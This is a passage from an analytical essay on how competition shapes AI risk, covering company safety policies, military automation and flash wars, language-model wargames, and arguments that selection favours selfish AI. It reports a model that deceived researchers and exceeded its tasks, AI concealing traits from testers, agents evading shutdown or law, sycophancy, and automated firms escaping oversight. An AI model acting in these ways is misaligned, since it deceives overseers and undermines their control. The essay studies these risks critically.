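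The law now limits this permission to some degree. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to satisfy rules in California and the European Union, bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI itself judges acceptable.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed a promise to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions, the first issued in September 2023, required safeguards for dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the new approach to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose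 their ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. The policy does not promise a delay when a less careful rival is level or ahead, which is the central concern of the race argument. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its willingness to be careful while it leads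 closely resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the front-runner is as safe as its lead allows.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest evidence so far that competition leads even careful companies to loosen their safety commitments, since the company's founders had left OpenAI partly to put more weight on safety. Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were behind the decision, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some asked why any other company should now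 make one.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition when it explained the change in February. Tests could not establish whether models had crossed the thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and no company could build the strictest safeguards by itself. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise partly because of what it expected rivals to do, the kind of decision Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about.

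The same explanation contains evidence against the race argument. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic also introduced stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons without waiting for others, at a cost it considered reasonable. Companies under competitive pressure can therefore copy each other's precautions too, at least while the precautions are fairly cheap.

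In July 2026, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that would guide the speed of the company's work. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said the pause hurt it competitively.

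Releases still came quickly. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI launched it that month with stronger safeguards, then released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the pace "breakneck". The race argument predicts a fast pace, but the pace alone does not show that OpenAI cut safety work, and the August pause suggests that safety work sometimes set the schedule.

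OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not because the model fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar. OpenAI held the model back even though it had expected a major improvement and its rivals were still releasing their models, which shows that competitive pressure does not always lead a company to release a product.

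The decision is weaker evidence about pressure that works only some of the time. Customers do not want an assistant that ignores instructions and deceives them, so commercial interest and safety both favored the same choice. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting because it already had a strong model on sale. A harder test would be a model that served its buyers well but endangered other people.

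On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Nine months earlier, according to Semafor, he had suggested that no single AI company could slow development unless regulators were involved. A company gives up less by pausing general release than by pausing training, as Anthropic had once promised to do, because it can keep developing models and using them internally.

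## Military competition and the handover of decisions to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues expect military competition to have a worse outcome than corporate competition, because a state that holds back a weapon may lose a war, while a company that holds back a model loses sales. Competitive pressure leads companies to skip tests, but it leads armies to hand combat decisions to machines one by one, until a single fault can start an unintended war.

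### From faster combat to a flash war

In this account, militaries can hand decisions to machines without anyone believing that machines ought to run wars. Sensors send commanders more information than their staffs can read, so AI systems that pick out what matters are useful straight away. An army with such systems reacts faster, and its opponent must adopt them too or react too late. Once both have them, combat speeds up again, and the minutes an officer takes to approve a strike become the slowest part of the process. Eventually officers cannot assess the battlefield quickly enough to decide well, and keeping them in charge becomes a handicap.

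Automated retaliation makes this gradual loss of control a sudden danger. If two states let their systems strike back without human approval, a false alarm on one side produces a real attack, which triggers the other side's system. The attacks and counterattacks then escalate too quickly for people to interrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flash war, after the flash crash of 2010.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates this handover with a story called "Automated Warfare". Officials begin by asking AI systems for advice, which proves reliably better than their own plans. A new technology then makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier, and the officials fear that a first strike could destroy their ability to retaliate. They would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. After years of insisting on a "human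 in the loop", they reluctantly give AI systems increasing control over retaliation. One day a system responds to a false alarm, the other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

The real cases behind the story support it unevenly. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues think that reporting it would probably have led to a nuclear counterattack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, write only that it could have led Soviet leaders to order one. The weaker wording is safer, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide. The case does show what an army loses when it removes people like him, since his doubt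 about the warning was the only safeguard that worked that night.

The other case is MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks, according to a 2014 leak. The leak suggested that it might one day counterattack by itself. This is weak evidence of a willingness to automate retaliation, because blocking an attack is not retaliating and the counterattacks were only a future possibility. The Soviet Union came closer to automating retaliation during the Cold War with a system known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once an operator had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, it transferred the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker,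 so a launch still depended on a person.

### Ten per cent against ninety-nine

Leaders may keep automating even if they understand the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who estimate that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 per cent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while refraining would bring a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. People at war often see it as a struggle for survival, so rational leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

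Whether that is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Let *D* be the badness of defeat and *E* the badness of extinction. If racing removes the risk of defeat altogether, the leader's expected loss is 0.10 × *E* from racing and 0.99 × *D* from not racing, so racing is rational only when *E* is less than 9.9 times *D*. Anyone who considers the end of humanity a hundred times as bad as a lost war should not race, even when defeat is almost certain. A leader who expects defeat to destroy the nation, and who gives no weight to anyone outside it, puts *E* close to *D* and races. This is the full enmity of Armstrong's model, which seemed too extreme for companies but is easier to imagine between states at war.

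The comparison treats the war as certain. If a leader puts the chance of war at one in ten, the expected loss from refraining falls to 0.099 × *D*, and racing is the better choice only if extinction is slightly less bad than defeat. The comparison also ignores the rival, who can make the same calculation. If both sides race and each runs an independent 10 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Racing also no longer removes the risk of defeat, because the two sides are level again.

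Assume that war is certain, that evenly matched states each have a 50 per cent chance of losing, and that a state that races alone has a 99 per cent chance of winning. Defeat counts as a loss of 100 and extinction as a loss of 400. The table gives each state's expected loss, with state A's first, so lower numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 50, 50 | 129, 41 |
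| **A races** | 41, 129 | 117, 117 |

A loses less by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and expect to lose 117 each, instead of the 50 each would expect to lose if both refrained. With these probabilities, the trap exists as long as extinction is between half as bad and about 4.9 times as bad as defeat. Above 5.4 times, each state does better by refraining even if the other races. The argument therefore holds for leaders who think extinction is only a few times worse than defeat, but not for those who give much weight to the rest of humanity or to future generations.

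Each side's risk can be treated as independent in another of the Overview's examples, in which AI-run bioweapons research might leak a deadly pathogen, because either side's laboratory could have the accident alone. But a flash war needs two automated systems reacting to each other. If one side keeps people in charge of retaliation, a false alarm can still cause a terrible attack, but those people could stop the escalation. Restraint by a single state therefore reduces the risk of a flash war by more than adding the two sides' risks suggests.

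Leaders have accepted large risks before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, applied similar reasoning when he ordered the military to integrate AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. He attached no probabilities, and nothing in the remark suggests that he was weighing extinction. But he was comparing the danger from the machine with the danger from a rival, as in the 10 versus 99 per cent comparison.

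### Reasons for armies to keep control

A weapon that acts unpredictably is of little use to an army, which exists to apply force on command. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought it unlikely that risk-averse government bureaucracies would lead the adoption of machine learning in anything as dangerous as nuclear operations. An enemy can fool such systems with doctored inputs or corrupt their training data. But states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike would be tempted to use them anyway, according to the same paper. The same fear moves the officials in the story "Automated Warfare", so the story is more plausible for a weak nuclear power than for a secure one.

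Militaries also tolerate accidents that would ruin a company. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. Four crashes killed 30 people during development, but the Pentagon continued the programme. Its manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. The Osprey is therefore good evidence that militaries field unsafe machines, but not that competition between states makes them do so.

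Sometimes giving up control is the purpose of automation. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other must swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that automating a nuclear launch could make a threat more believable in the same way, since a computer would carry it out even if doing so were suicidal. They tested this on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. The researchers randomly varied the kind of threat.

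All three studies gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than explicit threats that left the launch to people, though the results were inconsistent. The public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not. An imagined threat in a survey is very different from a real crisis, but the experiments suggest a motive for automation that is unrelated to speed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a flash war with a similar motive. In its scenario, leaders encode ever stricter "red lines" into their drone fleets to look tough during negotiations, until one border violation sets off the next.

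Delegation can also stay narrow. Machines already shoot down rockets aimed at ships, bases and vehicles because people react too slowly, and this has not led armies to automate whole campaigns. Automation can even slow a crisis down. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if software processes warning data faster, leaders have more time to think. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. A missile also takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so no one gains much from responding within milliseconds. Machine speed matters most when attacks land almost at once, as in cyberattacks and short-range combat.

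Scharre doubts that the narrow zones will stay narrow. He quotes Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals let machines decide and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad". One state's faster reactions make others less secure, so they automate in turn, and all of them end up with less control and no lasting advantage. No regulator can pause this competition between states the way one can halt stock trading when prices move too fast. The objection is therefore strong for nuclear launch and much weaker for cyber defence. The two overlap, though, because a cyberattack that damaged nuclear warning networks could look like preparation for a first strike.

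Another objection is to the term "arms race", which scholars usually reserve for abnormally fast growth in military spending. One definition that Scharre cites requires growth above 10 per cent a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5. In the 2020 fiscal year, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget, so doubling that sum would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 per cent. In an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre still put the share at barely 1 per cent and described a race to adopt the technology instead. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons.

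These figures are evidence against the phrase "arms race", but they are only weak evidence against the idea that competition pushes states to hand decisions to machines. Removing the need for an officer's approval from a piece of software costs almost nothing, so it would not show up in a budget. Scharre accepts the danger but prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. He also describes an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey.

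### What armies have delegated so far

The best-known case of a weapon choosing its own targets is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues, relying on a report to the UN Security Council, write that fully autonomous drones were probably first used in Libya in March 2020. The report's passage, quoted in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), describes weapons such as the Kargu-2 drone that could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This establishes what the drone could do after launch, but not whether a person or the software picked the target in any particular attack.

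In May 2021, Israel deployed in combat what Hendrycks and colleagues call the first AI-guided swarm of armed drones. Its Lavender system scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A person still makes the decision, at least formally. Israel was not racing an opponent with comparable AI when it used Lavender, so pressure to match an enemy's speed cannot explain why it delegated the assessment to a machine. The system's ability to assess far more people than officers could is enough to explain it.

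US officials now use the language of racing. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. On 30 September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). He promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). The Pentagon wants to launch the command by October 2027 and needs Congress to approve it. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

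The plan confirms the early steps of the argument, in which a state adopts autonomous systems quickly because it fears falling behind. It does not specify which decisions the machines will make. A command that buys and operates large numbers of drones could require an officer to approve every strike, but the more drones each officer supervises, the less time the officer has for each approval.

### Language models in wargames

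Faulty sensors and rigid rules are enough to start a flash war. Language models add another risk, because armies are considering them as advisers and their advice might be aggressive. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulations where a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The model chose each country's actions from 27 options, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios and scored the actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

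Every model escalated at the start, even in the scenario without an initial conflict, and none reduced tension significantly over the game. All of them built up their armies although they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, the figure was about 7 per cent. The researchers presented the study as a proof of concept, and the models it tested are now long out of date.

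Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with one small model and tested ways to reduce escalation. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Instructing it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. Users can reduce escalation with simple changes, at least in this model, though the games still escalated somewhat. These changes help only if users want restraint, and a commander who expects to lose by being cautious may leave the instruction out.

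In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, for a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time and could announce one action while taking another. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

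Payne also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a flash war. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into all-out nuclear war, but in both cases the model had already chosen a severe nuclear step. The accidents completed an escalation already under way, whereas in "Automated Warfare" a malfunction starts one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

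Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, though threats appeared in 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended nuclear use when it answered a single question but used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. The format clearly matters a great deal, and a long contest with a winner and a loser is closer to the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about.

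The benchmark's more troubling result is that the models often gave inconsistent answers. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Armies value predictability, so this should make them slower to delegate decisions to models. It also means that passing a test once is weak evidence of how a model will answer next time. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as often.

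All four studies tested the models alone. None recorded whether a human commander followed a model's advice, although armies are more likely to use the models as advisers than to put them in command. Rivera and colleagues suspected that commanders with more information than they can weigh would carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge even though nobody had ordered it.

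## The argument that natural selection favours AIs over people

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. A developer who builds a benevolent system does not prevent this, because others will build less benevolent ones that outcompete it. This argument is about which AI systems spread, whereas the arguments about companies and armies are about people who decide to take risks, such as a manager who cuts a test or a general who automates retaliation.

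On this account, competitive pressure can give the population of AI systems traits that no buyer or developer wanted, even if nobody acts recklessly. This can happen when buyers pick the most useful products and developers copy whatever sells.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. None of them mentions genes or living things:

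- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: individuals with some traits spread faster than individuals with others.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. He expects many systems instead of one, because companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to their own tasks. New systems resemble old ones because developers build on earlier versions, imitate rivals, and reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because people adopt the ones that are accurate, cheap or convenient. Web browsers developed in the same way. Google's Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually replaced Explorer with Edge, which uses the same technology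 as Chrome.

Hendrycks supports the conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how traits change over time. If copies keep their parents' traits exactly, the average value of a trait *z* changes in each generation by

Change in mean(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*)

where *w* is the number of copies a system leaves and the covariance measures how closely *w* and *z* rise together. Suppose that 10 per cent of AI agents have a trait that earns them 10 per cent more copies than the rest. Their share rises to 10.9 per cent after one generation, passes half after 24 and reaches 93 per cent after 50. For people, 24 generations take about six centuries. Developers can release several versions of an AI system in a year, and Hendrycks imagines self-modifying systems that go through many generations in minutes.

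The conditions are easy to meet, and Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres and car designs among the things that evolve this way. He accepts that the open question is how intense the selection will be. The danger also depends on which traits selection favours, so the argument rests mostly on the second premise.

### Selfishness without a motive

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it tends to spread a system's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. This requires no malice, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. Likewise, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless is selfish even if it has no concept of a person. A chatbot is also selfish in this sense if it is so charming that its users protest when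 the company wants to switch it off.

His main example compares two instructions that companies might give their AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options plus illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it does better whenever breaking the law would be profitable and go unnoticed. Its owner gains business, and the looser instruction spreads as other companies copy it.

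The advantage depends on enforcement. If stealing a trade secret is worth 100 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, theft is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds 2,000. The example also starts with a person who wrote the looser instruction, so it is a better illustration of how a bad choice can spread than of how a bad trait can arise without one. Hendrycks's other examples cover the second case. When people try to reward a model for being right, they actually reward it for saying what they believe is right, so training can favour flattery and convenient omissions that no developer requested.

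An obvious objection is that people can refuse to select such systems. When Hendrycks restated the argument with Mazeika and Woodside in June 2023, they responded by citing OpenAI and Anthropic, which both turned to commerce despite their founding aims. They concluded that employees' sincere concern could not withstand evolutionary pressure. Two cases are weak support for that conclusion, and the later record is mixed, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both cases also show pressure changing companies, not models. A company can become more commercial and still train obedient models, so the claim that models grow selfish needs separate evidence.

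### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack them or stop those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise is true in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness belongs to blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces.

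Boudry and Friederich count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they think AI still meets this criterion. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI in the same way by selecting the deadliest systems.

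Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix, arguing that people who seem to be choosing are often passing on competitive pressure, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Even if some developers select against selfish traits, their rivals may not, and users may depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it once such traits appear.

Competition constrains buyers and developers, but that does not settle what it rewards. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and a crash can ruin an airline. Hendrycks also uses aviation, but as a case for regulation, since deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years under a strict regulator. Both explanations require people to be able to see failures, as they can with plane crashes,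 but a user may never notice that an assistant left out something inconvenient.

Hendrycks argues that breeders who select against a trait can end up selecting for hiding it. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect to be caught. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran.

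Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, since a system has no reason to hide its selfishness unless it is already selfish. For evolution to create the trait, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and correcting it. Their reply weakens the claim that selection would produce selfishness from nothing, but it does not address a system that acquires a selfish goal by accident in training and then conceals it, a danger they set aside because it is not Darwinian.

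In the earlier calculation, the harmful trait gives agents a 10 per cent advantage. If designers find and remove more than about 9 per cent of the agents that have it in each generation, the trait becomes rarer. The tests can therefore be imperfect, but they need to keep working from one generation to the next, even though the harmful agents that survive each round are the ones the last test missed.

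### Cooperation

Selection does not always favour conflict. Vampire bats feed group members that have failed to find blood, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks considers the main explanations and argues that each could make AI systems cooperate with one another while leaving people out:

- Reciprocity lasts only while the other side can return the favour, and people may have little to offer systems far more capable than they are.
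- Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to people.
- Group selection favours groups that work well together, and a group made up only of AI systems could outperform a mixed one.

These replies are convincing only for AI systems that no longer need people. While people still own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide what to buy, an AI system has plenty of reasons to serve them. Hendrycks's case against cooperation is therefore a prediction about a late stage, and it assumes that people will have given up much of their control by then.

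Experiments on cooperation among AI agents give mixed results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which agents played a donation game over ten generations, and the higher-scoring half of each generation survived to advise the next. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, so the starting model can matter as much as the selection. The agents also cooperated only with each other, which Hendrycks would expect.

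### What markets select for

Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment because they found most arguments about AI evolution abstract. They set up markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were altered copies of a successful agent's prompt.

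In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes made no difference, but agents lost one unit for each token (a small chunk of text) they wrote, so they broke even at 100 tokens per answer. In a neutral version, the researchers removed agents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
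|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Nobody asked for wrong answers in the second market, but agents that wrote less cost less and also calculated worse. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. The agents could not have planned these outcomes, since they had no memory and never learned the payment rules. It is less clear that fines raised accuracy, because accuracy also rose under random removal, though not significantly. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate.

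This is good evidence for the part of Hendrycks's argument that does not depend on bad intentions. It also complicates the domestication objection, because the researchers set the payment rules much as breeders would and still got a trait they had not accounted for. Real customers would abandon a service that was wrong nine times out of ten, if they checked its answers. The experiment provides little evidence about desire for power or resistance to shutdown, since the agents could only submit answers.

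There is less evidence about what real users select for. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El and Zou, who trained models to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased as well. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that real products face the opposite pressure. He says companies, regulators and customers push for obedient and helpful systems, to the point where the systems become annoyingly cautious and flatter their users.

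Boudry counts sycophancy as a sign of successful domestication, while Hendrycks lists it among the harmful traits that selection can favour. Both descriptions fit, because a flattering model is obedient and also spreads by telling people what they want to hear at the expense of their longer-term interests.

The definition of selfishness causes much of this disagreement. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders, but that this would explain nothing. Hendrycks's definition is similarly broad. It covers both an efficient machine that puts somebody out of work and an agent that deceives its owners to avoid shutdown, and evidence that selection favours the first does not show that it favours the second.

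### Breeding without a breeder

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They also challenge the comparison between AIs and domestic animals, and Boudry quotes and answers their objections.

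Farmers select animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which do not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming less controllable. But a chess program does one narrow task and has no understanding of its own situation, as he and Friederich had pointed out, so it is weak evidence about whether people can control general-purpose agents.

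Müller and his co-authors also argue that control of AI is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and online platforms may favour versions that hold attention or slip past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and crops, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. His reply holds as long as tastes vary, but in Hendrycks's example of the two legal instructions, all the companies want profit.

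Boudry concedes that attention-seeking systems may do harm, as cigarettes do, but attributes the harm to people who want money and not to blind evolution. This distinction matters for assigning blame, but it matters less for Hendrycks's conclusion, because a product that people deliberately make addictive still spreads even though it harms its users.

The two sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they accept that Hendrycks's argument would then apply. Boudry thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive.

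They also disagree about how close this is. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions become parents of the next. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that success depends on coding tests that people chose, so people still decide which agents reproduce. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoked the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave threat does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in regulation, because nobody had defined it in terms a regulator could measure.

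## Automated economies that no longer need people

Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will stop cooperating with people once people have little to offer them. TASRA includes a story about how ordinary business decisions could bring an entire economy to that point. The story is about the production web, a self-sufficient group of automated companies that Critch first described in 2021.

### The production web

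Critch and Russell imagine a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies turn it into "management assistants", programs that study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies in nearly every industry use it to replace layers of management, sometimes up to the chief executive. One developer then builds a version that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software.

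Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than a person. Productivity soars, prices fall, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. A few companies keep human workers on principle, but they cannot match their rivals' prices. Eventually, almost every company has either failed or fully automated.

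Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they negotiate and deliver faster. Companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begin to deal with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can now run without outside input. They still sell cheap goods to everyone else, but no longer depend on those sales.

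No visible event marks when this arrangement becomes harmful. The companies' software learned by imitating human executives to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Auditors cannot work out how the companies make so much so cheaply, and even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, people rely on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity has to decide when and how to shut the web down physically. The best case is decades of hardship, possibly with famine, and the worst is war with the companies or extinction.

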